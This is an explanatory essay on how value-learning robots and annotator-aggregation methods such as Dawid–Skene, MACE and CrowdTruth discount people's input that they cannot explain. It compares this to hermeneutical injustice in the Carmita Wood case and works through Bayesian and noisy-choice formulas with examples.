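# When value learners discount people whose concerns they cannot represent

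## Learning values from people, and concerns the learner cannot represent

A value learner is a computer system that infers what people want from their choices, corrections, demonstrations or ratings. Examples include a household robot that adjusts to its owner's shoves and the model, used in training chatbots, that learns from human comparisons. A value learner can learn only values that its designers or training data gave it some means of representing, and many give less weight to input they cannot explain. Philosophers call a similar problem among people hermeneutical injustice. Their standard example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in 1974 because of what people now call sexual harassment. New York State refused her unemployment benefits.

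Clanchy (2023) sets out the order of events in a philosophy thesis, *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. Wood, a Black single mother of two, started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to work there as an administrative assistant, a job that put her in regular contact with a distinguished professor who kept touching her. Under the strain she developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When an official at the Department of Labor asked her why, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the official turned down her claim. In 1975 she sought help from Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's consciousness-raising group, where women compared experiences that each had thought were her own private trouble. All of them had been through something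 similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for what had happened to them so they could advertise it. Someone suggested "sexual harassment".

The account of the interview comes from Susan Brownmiller's 1999 memoir *In Our Time*, and a document from the time does not quite match it. In the April 1975 press release *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné attributed the word "personal" to the state's unemployment service, which they said had also called Wood's reasons "non-compelling" and ruled that harassment and its physical effects were not good cause for leaving a job. If they were right, the office had by then heard at least some of what happened. The release is a campaign document written after the group had found its term, so it is weak evidence of what Wood said at her first interview. But it leaves open whether she lacked the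 words or the office lacked a category that would have made her words count.

Miranda Fricker, the philosopher who made the case well known, starts from the concepts that nearly everyone in a society can use and expect others to understand. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, uses the term hermeneutical marginalisation for the position of groups that have less than a fair share in forming these shared concepts. Hermeneutical injustice is the wrong of being unable to make an important experience understood because one's group had too little part in shaping them. It differs from testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to believe a speaker less. Fricker thinks that Wood herself could not fully make sense of how she was treated, but other philosophers dispute this.

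Wood could presumably have told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) explains why this would not have been enough, using the philosopher Rachel Fraser's idea that a concept fits a speaker's purpose when the hearer is likely to draw from it the conclusions the speaker needs. An official in 1974 was unlikely to conclude from "he made me feel uncomfortable" that the professor had seriously wronged Wood and that the state owed her benefits. An official who had the concept of sexual harassment might well have drawn those conclusions from "he sexually harassed me".

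Wood (1975), in *Woman Alone*, reports that about 275 women attended the public meeting in Ithaca, New York, in May 1975. In the transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), a secretary recalls blaming her trouble with her boss on her own inability to cope, and says that hearing the others was changing her mind. She also says that a friend took the matter to Cornell's personnel director, who asked whether the boss was touching her. The boss was not, but he was using his power over her job to punish her for ending their relationship. By her account, this did not interest the director, whose notion of harassment covered only touching.

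### What a value learner takes in and gives out

People give a value learner several kinds of evidence. Someone can show a robot how to do a task, or push its arm aside halfway through one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies these two kinds and lists others, including steering the robot by remote control, comparing two of its performances, and writing down a rough objective for it. For chatbots, the evidence is mostly comparisons. An annotator (a person paid or invited to label or compare outputs) reads two answers and picks the better one.

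The learner outputs a utility function (engineers also say "reward function"), a rule that scores every possible outcome. The learner, or another system in training, then aims for high scores. Some learners produce a single best guess at this function, while others keep a list of candidates and assign each a probability.

Nobody can search through every conceivable scoring rule, so designers narrow the search. They do it in part by choosing features, which are properties of an outcome, such as speed or cost, that the learner can count as mattering to someone. In the simplest designs the score is a weighted sum of features. Take a robot that carries cups around a kitchen, with two features to work with:

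utility = w₁ × (shortness of the path) + w₂ × (distance from the person's body)

Learning then means finding the two weights. The hypothesis space is the set of human objectives the learner can consider, which here is every possible pair of weights. The formula does not include the height of the cup above the table, so no pair of weights can express that a person cares about it, however often she demonstrates it.

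Designers can also use a neural network, which learns its own features from data. The hypothesis space is then much larger and harder to describe, but as Bobu and colleagues point out, even a complex model is not guaranteed to cover everything people might want.

### The noisy-choice rule

To get from a choice to a utility function, the learner needs some assumption about how people choose. It would be unwise to assume that they always pick what they like best, since hands slip and attention wanders. The usual assumption is that better options are more probable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

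P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility of the choice)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each option's probability is its right-hand side divided by the total across all options, so that the probabilities add up to one. When a choice has an uncertain outcome, the utility in the formula is the expected, or average, utility.

The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. Suppose option A is worth 2 to someone and option B is worth 1. At β = 0, the utilities have no effect and she picks A half the time. At β = 1 she picks A about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 about 99%. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks A approaches 100%.

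With only two options, the rule becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β × U_A) / [exp(β × U_A) + exp(β × U_B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into rankings. It usually gives every item a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Setting s = exp(β × U) makes the two formulas identical. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β × U_A) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (U_A − U_B))], so the probability depends only on β times the difference in utility. Comparisons alone therefore cannot separate β from the utility difference, and a careful person with a mild preference can produce the same record of choices as a careless person with a strong one.

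β also governs how much the learner takes from each choice. Suppose that it is weighing two hypotheses, one on which A is better than B by one unit and one on which B is better by one unit, and the person picks A. At β = 1 this choice is 2.7 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so the odds shift by that factor. At β = 0.1 the factor is only 1.1. At β = 0 both hypotheses make the choice equally probable, the odds stay where they were, and the learner gains nothing from what the person did. A low β is a way of discounting somebody.

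In much of the older work β is a constant that the designer sets once. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate it from the person's input, and call the result situational confidence: an estimate of how well any of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person is doing. (They write the rule with costs in place of utilities, which reverses a sign and changes nothing else.)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this kind of noise describes people well. People often depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as by weighing losses more heavily than gains or misjudging small probabilities. They also act for reasons that a single score captures poorly. A choice that looks improbable may come from a bias, a slip or a concern that the learner has no feature for, and the formula uses one number to cover all three. Trying to learn people's biases along with their preferences does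 not remove the difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a learner that favours simpler explanations cannot always rule out absurd ones that fit the behaviour equally well, such as that people are trying to get what they want least.

### When the concern lies outside the hypothesis space

Misspecification occurs when what a person wants lies outside the learner's hypothesis space. Bobu and colleagues use the example of a kitchen robot whose owner wants it to keep cups close to the table, perhaps so that a dropped cup has less far to fall. The robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. When she pushes the arm down, the push takes effort but does little to improve the path's length or its distance from her body.

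An ordinary learner will still draw a conclusion from this. It uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the push under that hypothesis, then divides by the total. Suppose it started with two equally likely hypotheses, and the push had a probability of 0.001 if she wants short paths and 0.003 if she wants the arm away from her body. After the division, the hypotheses have probabilities of 25% and 75%, so the learner is now 75% sure of an objective under which her push had only a 0.003 probability. The division hides this problem because it compares the hypotheses only with one another and drops the information that all of them predicted the push badly. Bobu and colleagues stress that keeping a full set of probabilities instead of a single best guess doesn't solve this, because the probabilities are calculated on the assumption that one of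 the hypotheses is right.

### Four ways a concern can fail to count

A value learner can end up ignoring what somebody cares about for quite different reasons, and the later sections keep four of them apart.

A value learner may miss a person's concerns because it has no evidence from her. Someone who never handled the robot or joined the pool of annotators contributes nothing to what it learns, even if its features could have represented her concerns well. Farley described a similar gap when she told the Ithaca meeting that nobody had ever collected figures on sexual harassment at work. The organisers handed round a questionnaire to start collecting them.

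She may have been understood but outvoted, meaning that the learner has the relevant feature and her input, but other people's input outweighs it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that applied alignment methods typically pool preferences across many people. If nine annotators in ten prefer answer A, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all ten puts A ahead by about 2.2 units (the logarithm of nine, with β set to 1), and a system that aims for the highest score will produce A every time. Whether that is fair depends on what was at stake for the tenth annotator. The model would give the same 2.2 units if all ten mildly preferred A and each picked B one time in ten by accident, so a reader cannot tell from the pooled number whether anyone dissented.

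The learner may have discarded her input as noise. The input was improbable under every hypothesis, so the learner set β low and the robot kept carrying cups at the old height. This is the right response to input that really is noise, and it is why the learner has β.

Or the learner may have misread her input as a different concern, as it did when it took the push for a wish to keep the arm at a distance. A human case in the Ithaca transcript illustrates this. An eighteen-year-old said that students had jeered at her while she served beer in a delicatessen. At the time she did not recognise what was going on. She only knew that the job made her "uptight", and she quit. A value learner that describes jobs by their pay, hours and distance from home would have to explain her leaving by one of those. It would perhaps conclude that she wanted better wages, and might recommend a busier bar. In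 fact she went into housecleaning, to keep away from the public. If that paid no better, her new job would contradict the learner's explanation of why she quit the old one, and the learner might well treat the new choice as noise.

Only discarding and misreading result from missing concepts. Recruiting more people helps those whom nobody asked, and a different rule for combining preferences may help those whom the majority outvoted, but neither gives a learner a feature it lacks. Real cases can be hard to classify, as Wood's shows. If she said only that her reasons were personal, the official discarded an answer he could not interpret. If the office heard about the professor and filed the matter under private difficulties, it misread her. If it understood her complaint and ruled that women had to put up with such things, she was overruled, which is closer to being outvoted. Brownmiller's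 account best fits the first possibility, and the press release fits either of the others.

Of the two failures that involve missing concepts, misreading is probably harder to catch. An estimate of β near zero at least signals a problem, whereas a learner that has misread someone may report high confidence. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method. When a person wants something outside the hypothesis space, the robot may still explain her current input fairly well and so treat the mismatch as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as hypothesis spaces become more expressive, because more expressive spaces can explain nearly any single action. The only remedy they see in that case is much more input from the person, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

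## How a learner decides that a person's input is unexplainable

A learner using only Bayes' rule cannot tell that all its hypotheses are bad. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues addressed this by having the robot also infer β, which measures how well an objective explains the person's input. If her input looks random under every objective on the robot's list, then either she was acting at random or her objective is not on the list. Their method detects this situation but cannot tell which explanation is right. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble with discounting.

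### Inferring the objective and β together

For demonstrations, the robot keeps a grid of probabilities. Each column is a candidate objective, written θ, and each row is a candidate value of β. Bobu and colleagues used 19 objectives, each a different weighting of three features, and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. All 171 cells started with the same probability. When someone guides the arm through the task, the robot updates every cell:

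new b(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

The middle term comes from the noisy-choice rule. The robot scores the demonstrated path under θ and compares it with 1,500 other paths the arm could have taken. If one objective explains the demonstration well, probability concentrates in that objective's column at a high β. If none does, the probability spreads across all the columns in the rows with the lowest β.

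Choices alone cannot separate β from the strength of a preference, so the method gives every θ the same length. It therefore estimates a low β for someone who cares only mildly about something.

At β = 0, the person's input is equally probable under every objective, so it doesn't change the robot's prior beliefs about what she wants. If the robot assigns all probability to β = 0, it plans as though she had never touched it, without needing a separate instruction to ignore her.

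A designer can also add an explicit test. For each objective, the robot finds the most probable β. If that value is below a threshold ε for every objective, the robot flags the input as unexplainable. It won't flag the input if β reaches ε for even one objective, including a wrong one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the designer choose ε by calibrating it on a few simulated demonstrations.

They offer two responses when a robot flags a person's input as unexplainable. If the two are working together, such as carrying something, the robot can stop and ask her what she meant. In what they call assistive applications, where the robot works close to someone who occasionally corrects it, they think it may be appropriate to discard the correction and carry on. The choice depends on the kind of work and doesn't take into account how important the matter is to the person.

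### Ten choices and a missing feature

A small example shows how the results differ between people. Suppose a travel-planning assistant describes plans by two features, speed and cheapness, and assumes that each user wants only one of them. β is either 0 or 2. The four combinations of objective and β start out equally probable. The assistant watches each user make ten choices between two plans. In every choice, one plan is faster by one unit and one is cheaper by one unit, and sometimes the same plan is both.

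Someone who wants speed and has a β of 2 takes the faster plan with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the slower one with probability 0.12. At β = 0, they are equally likely to take either plan.

Ana takes the faster plan nine times and the cheaper plan five times. Bea always takes the plan that leaves her more time to rest, and the assistant has no feature for rest. Her choice happens to be the faster plan five times and the cheaper plan five times. Cleo also always takes the more restful plan, but in the choices she faces, that is more often the cheaper plan (eight times) than the faster one (five times). The first four rows of the table give the probability of each woman's exact sequence of choices, in chances per 100,000.

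| | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants speed, β = 2 | 3,803 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants cheapness, β = 2 | 1 | 1 | 515 |
| Wants speed, β = 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Wants cheapness, β = 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Resulting belief that she wants speed | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Resulting belief that she wants cheapness | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Resulting belief that β = 0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

The assistant models Ana correctly. It assigns a 99% probability to Bea choosing at random, and after ten choices its probabilities for her goal are still 50/50. The threshold test would flag her, so a designer who looked at the flags could at least find her. The test would not flag Cleo, because the more probable β under "wants cheapness" is 2. The assistant will start offering Cleo cheap plans, some of which will be exhausting.

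More data of the same kind makes Cleo's case worse. After twenty choices in the same proportions, the assistant would be 97% sure that she wants cheapness, and its belief that β = 0 would drop to about 7%. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more data and making it diverse. In this example only the diversity would help, because new input works only if it breaks the link between the missing feature and the known one.

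Bea and Cleo were perfectly consistent. If the assistant had rest as a third feature and again started with equal probabilities, the same ten choices would lead it to assign a 99% probability that Bea wants rest and a 98% probability that Cleo does.

### Reading a single push

A grid is practical for demonstrations, which the robot can study afterwards. A push in the middle of a task needs an answer while the person still has her hand on the arm, so Bobu and colleagues take a shortcut. They assume that she first decides how to change the features the robot knows about, and then makes the change with as little effort as she can, give or take some noise. The robot measures her push u, works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and computes

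β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind effort. The formula gives the β that makes her push most probable. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that probability is −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β. As β grows, the first term falls at a rate proportional to the wasted effort, while the second term rises. Their sum peaks where its derivative is zero, and solving for β gives the formula.

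Suppose the robot can represent its arm's distance from the table. If a person pushes the arm straight down, almost all her effort goes into changing that distance, so β̂ is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm drops a little, a much gentler push could have lowered it as far, so β̂ is low and the robot treats the push as being about something other than distance from the table.

The robot judges a new β̂ by comparing it with values from pushes already known to be explained or unexplained. Bobu and colleagues collected these pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes concerned a feature the robot had. They then fitted one distribution of β̂ to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. At run time, the robot uses the two distributions to estimate how likely a new push is to be explained, and scales its weight update from zero,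 if the push is certainly unexplained, to the full amount, if it is certainly explained.

The estimate β̂ depends on how much effort a person wastes, and people waste effort for many reasons. Suppose that lowering the arm takes a downward push of strength 5, and that sideways force has no effect on anything the robot knows about. A person who pushes down with strength 5 and sideways with strength 1 wastes 26 − 25 = 1 unit of squared effort. A person with a tremor who pushes down just as hard but jerks sideways with strength 5 wastes 50 − 25 = 25 units. Her β̂ is 25 times lower, although she wants the same thing and the robot has a feature for it. The robot estimates β̂ from one instant of the push, so a single jerk could determine whether it treats her input as unexplainable.

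This is an inference from the formula; Bobu and colleagues report no test with people who have tremors. Their user study recruited from a campus community and had no participants over 30. Calibrating the robot on pushes from people with tremors would probably help, though it might also make explained and unexplained pushes harder to tell apart. Bobu and colleagues suggest that assistive robots discard unexplained input, and these robots are the most likely to have users whose movements look inefficient.

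Unsteady movement is weak evidence that a person's wishes are unclear. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, a 2026 study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, recruited ten adults with severe physical impairments. On a standard scale of functional independence, they averaged 48.1 out of 91 for movement and 33.9 out of 35 for cognition. The study used what they put into words to infer how fast they wanted a robot to move and how close they would let it come, so they did not have to push anything.

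### What the 2020 experiments found

Bobu and colleagues first tried the method on demonstrations, asking 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop, which is the ordinary noise that β is meant to account for. Pooling all 12 lowered the most probable β from about 100, its value for one good demonstration, to about 1.

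They then asked for demonstrations that kept the coffee away from the demonstrator's body, but the robot had no feature for this. None of the robot's candidate objectives explained the demonstrations well, and it put most of its probability on the lowest values of β, as intended.

The same request produced a failure when the starting position changed. Some people kept the cup away from themselves along a route that also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. Bobu and colleagues call the behaviour reasonable in both cases, since the robot either does the task well using another feature or detects that it cannot explain the input. That seems too generous, because avoiding the laptop protects the person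 only while the laptop stays where it is. If somebody moves it, the robot may carry hot coffee past her with full confidence that it is doing what she asked.

A fourth request, to keep the cup close to the table, concerned a feature that the robot did have. Most people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best possible path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Sensible demonstrations looked sloppy by that standard, and a single one did not clearly identify the objective, though all 12 together did. A robot can give people's input less weight even on a concern it can represent, because they understand that concern differently from the engineer who wrote the formula. This gives the worry about tremors some indirect support.

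The main test was a two-by-two study in which 12 participants corrected a robot. One factor was the learning method. The robot either kept β fixed, and so learned from every push, or estimated β and discounted pushes it could not explain. The other factor was whether the robot had the feature that the participant was correcting. In two of the four tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Bobu and colleagues first showed each participant the right path so that everyone would teach the same objective.

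The experiment measured regret, here the gap between the feature values of the desired path and those of the path the robot took. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β gave lower regret than the other method (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights also shifted less along the way (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably. With 12 people, the experiment can't rule out that discounting makes learning slightly worse in that case, but a large effect would probably have shown.

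In the questionnaires, participants noticed less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). Discounting spared them from having to undo what the robot would have wrongly learned. They did not report that this robot understood them better (p = 0.46) or completed the task better (p = 0.35). That is about what one should expect, because neither version could learn what the participant wanted when the robot lacked the feature, and both learned it when the robot had the feature.

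### When ignoring someone is safer than mislearning from her

The argument for discounting starts from what happens when β is fixed, the alternative that Bobu and colleagues tested. In one of their examples, a person pushes a robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only relevant feature is distance from the table. With β fixed, the robot interprets each push as evidence about the height she wants, so its weights jump about and the arm starts to oscillate. Estimating β prevents the oscillation, although the cup stays tilted. A learner that controls more than a cup could do correspondingly more damage by acting confidently on preferences nobody meant to express.

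This is a convincing case against learning from everything. 

The result is much weaker evidence against asking, because the study never tested it. The study compared two robots that didn't ask questions, and the one that did less performed better.

When the robot ignores someone, it also falls back on what it believed before, so whether ignoring her is safe depends on that default. In the study, the default left a cup of coffee at the wrong angle. A person with unusual needs may lose a good deal when the robot ignores her, while someone whose wishes resemble those of the people who set the default loses little.

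The published algorithm computes β̂ from the current push alone and keeps no record of earlier pushes that it could not explain. If someone makes the same correction fifty times, the algorithm gives it the same small weight each time, even though fifty identical corrections are strong evidence that she is not acting at random. Discarding a push seems defensible at first, but much less so as a permanent response. Bobu and colleagues hoped that low confidence would one day prompt a robot to switch to a richer set of hypotheses, which is one way to let a learner acquire concepts.

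### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human noise. A better algorithm would not fully remove this difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case for the observer, in which it already knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

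Even then, any reward function is compatible with what Bea does, because it can be paired with a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward. Her choices fit equally well with the theories that she wants rest and is good at getting it, that she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, and that she hates rest and always does the opposite of what would serve her.

Preferring the simplest theory does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The fixed-routine theory is short by this measure because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. The theory that she always defeats her own purposes is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, so simplicity cannot rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove,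 that the sensible theory is longer than the absurd ones because it has to record how strong each of her biases is and where it applies.

More observation does not help, because the rival theories predict the same behavior for everything she will ever do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, calls such theories "prediction-identical" and notes that their relative probability never changes. Two such theories are interchangeable for a physicist, but not for a robot that is going to act on one of them, because they lead to opposite actions.

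The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation cannot supply. The noisy-choice rule contains one such assumption, that β is never negative, which excludes people who systematically defeat their own purposes. With that assumption, and with rest included in the list of features, ten choices were enough to understand Bea. The rule does not determine which features belong on the list.

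Repeat-question tests can still detect some kinds of noise. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will give different answers on different days, while someone with an unmodelled aim mostly will not. But systematic mistakes also recur, so these tests can't distinguish them from aims. To call a stable pattern a mistake, somebody has to judge what the person ought to have wanted or done, and people differ in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that any division of behaviour into aims and errors carries information about the culture and personality of whoever made it.

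Training chatbots involves the same judgment. Engineers usually treat β as one fixed number, but the 2026 paper *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies it so that comparisons likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less. That may well improve the result, but it requires deciding first which comparisons are biased.

### Robot learning in 2026

When the robot of 2020 learned from demonstrations, one β covered all its features at once, though for pushes it already estimated β feature by feature. Bobu's later work splits the β for demonstrations too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, so that a person can be careful about keeping a cup upright and inattentive to the laptop in the same demonstration:

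P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ is the value of the first feature along the path and θ₁ is how much the person cares about it. If β₁ is close to zero, the robot can learn almost nothing about θ₁ from the demonstrations. A robot that sees a person carry cups past a laptop at widely varying distances cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was paying attention to the coffee instead.

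The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then says which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. This reverses the 2020 response, because the robot now asks about a feature when the person seems not to care about it.

In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues compared requests that named the uncertain feature with bare requests and with requests that followed a display of the robot's current behaviour. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Much of the advantage came from weighting people's input on the assumption that they had attended to the uncertain feature. When the analysis made that assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.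 Naming the feature seems to help partly because it justifies the assumption.

The robot can only ask about features on its list, and a language model prunes the list first. Merker and colleagues instruct the model to keep what "a typical human would consider necessary" for the task and to drop a feature if its relevance is unclear. In their simulation, this correctly removed an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated person was designed not to care about. A real person with a severe apple allergy might care a great deal about the apple, but this robot would never ask her about it. Her concern would be discounted at this earlier stage, without a low β to show it. As a possible extension, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask people whether an uncertain feature matters to them.

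*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions. The robot shows two paths that differ on an uncertain feature, and the person picks one. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 participants, both the new starting beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on led to better learned rewards. The explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but did not significantly improve participants' sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). One participant was unsure how to weigh the named feature against everything else.

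The mathematics partly supports that unease. When the robot tells someone to focus on one feature, Merker and colleagues set β to zero for all the others, so the robot treats her answer as evidence about that feature only. If she chose for another reason, the robot misinterprets her answer. Features that the language model judged irrelevant start with weights close to zero, and answers given under an instruction to focus on a different feature can't change those weights.

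In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) interpret corrections differently, assuming only that the person prefers the corrected path to the one the robot had planned. Their method does not consider wasted effort, which should help someone with a tremor, though they do not test this. They also use the timing of the correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse until the person stepped in. That assumption could mislead the robot about someone who needs longer to reach the robot's arm.

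Their data set of 876 corrections from 120 people is much larger than those in the other studies. Comparing corrected with planned behaviour worked well for inferring the goal of a task, and the combined method did about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on. But the method still uses a fixed set of features, such as progress towards the goal and how legible the motion is. It also assumes the same amount of noise in every correction, and has no counterpart to situational confidence. If a person corrects the arm for a reason outside those features, the learner will treat the correction as evidence about progress or legibility instead of discarding it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, another 2026 paper, addresses the limits of a fixed set by letting people name missing features in words.

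## How annotator-quality scores treat disagreement as error

Annotation projects face the robot's problem with many people at once. A company that wants software to recognise offensive messages might pay several hundred annotators to label examples, and some of them will click through without reading. The company usually has no answer key, so it estimates each person's reliability, called her competence score, from how well her answers fit everyone else's. If her score is low, the company may give her answers less weight or remove them.

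### Estimating the true labels and the error rates together

The classic method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often clinicians make mistakes, without knowing the truth about the patient. In its example, anaesthetists rate 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses these ratings. The Dawid and Skene method assumes that each patient has one true rating. It gives each anaesthetist a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each answer for each possible true rating.

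Anyone who knew the true ratings could find the error rates by counting, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable ratings. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for instance by taking the majority answer on each item.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator departs from them.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, trusting annotators with low error rates more.
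4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. (From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities, so an annotator can be charged with a fraction of an error.)

Step 3 is Bayes' rule:

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, a₁) × θ₂(k, a₂) × …

Here πₖ is how common label k is overall, and θ₁(k, a₁) is the probability that annotator 1 answers a₁ when the truth is k. Suppose two annotators who are right 90% of the time call a message fine, and a third who is right 60% of the time calls it offensive. If both labels are equally common, the odds that the message is fine are (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6), or 54 to 1. If the third annotator were also right 90% of the time, the odds would be 9 to 1.

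With two labels, an answer from an annotator with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the label she chose by p / (1 − p). At 50% accuracy this factor is one, so her answers don't change the odds, just as a robot learns nothing from a person whose β it estimates to be zero.

The table of error rates can capture consistent disagreement as well as carelessness. If someone regularly labels as offensive what others call fine, the method learns this and adjusts for it by converting her answers into predictions of what the others would have said. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, describes all the entries off the table's diagonal as probabilities of "making mistakes".

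The method also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. People who share an outlook violate this assumption because they depart from the majority on the same items. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, illustrate the problem with three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. According to the estimates, the second reader missed 36% of cases of pleural thickening, against 24% and 25% for the other two, and raised false alarms about three times as often. Walter and Irwig conclude that he was either less accurate or using a different diagnostic strategy, but add that correlated errors by the two readers who agreed would also fit the figures. It was impossible to tell from the X-ray ratings which explanation was correct.

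Researchers still use the approach. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes recovering the unknown ground truth as the primary goal of combining labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method for combining labels from several language models.

### MACE: either the right answer or spam

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a simpler model for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. MACE stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. It rests on a short story about where labels come from:

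- Each item has one true label.
- Each time an annotator meets an item, she spams with probability 1 − θ.
- If she isn't spamming, she gives the true label.
- If she is spamming, she picks a label according to her own fixed habits, whatever the item is.

The number θ is the annotator's competence. The software is given only the answers and looks for the true labels, competences and habits that make those answers most probable. Hovy and colleagues assume that annotators are always right when they try. They admit that this is not true of real annotators, but it keeps the model simple enough to learn from data of unknown quality. In the version that worked best, they also start from the belief that almost every annotator either tried or did not care.

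It follows from the story that anyone who gives a label other than the true one was spamming at that moment. MACE has no hypothesis on which an item has two right answers. A person whose community reads a message differently is outside its hypothesis space, and the only explanation it has left for her answer is that she wasn't trying. ("Spam" is less of an accusation than it sounds, since researchers in this field often use the word for any departure from the correct label.)

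Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to weight annotators' answers, and they count it as an advantage that nobody is excluded. But a score that ranks annotators is also a convenient way to choose whom to drop, and other researchers have used MACE's scores for that.

### CrowdTruth and average kappa

In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) object to methods that enforce consensus, because disagreement may mean that a sentence is ambiguous or that the available labels are poor. They score items and labels as well as annotators, and let each score affect the others, so disagreement lowers an annotator's score less when everybody disagrees about the item.

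Her own score, however, is the product of two measures of agreement:

worker quality = agreement with other individuals × agreement with the rest of the group combined

CrowdTruth allows an item to have several defensible answers, but it still judges annotators by how closely they agree with the others. This allowance for ambiguity helps least when a minority is small. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 people, 19 of whom choose A while one chooses B. The item looks clear because almost everyone agrees, so the person who chose B gets a heavy penalty, which would be lower if the group had split evenly. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between individuals could reveal "communities of thought", but averaging that agreement into one score per person hides these communities.

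A more basic filter uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

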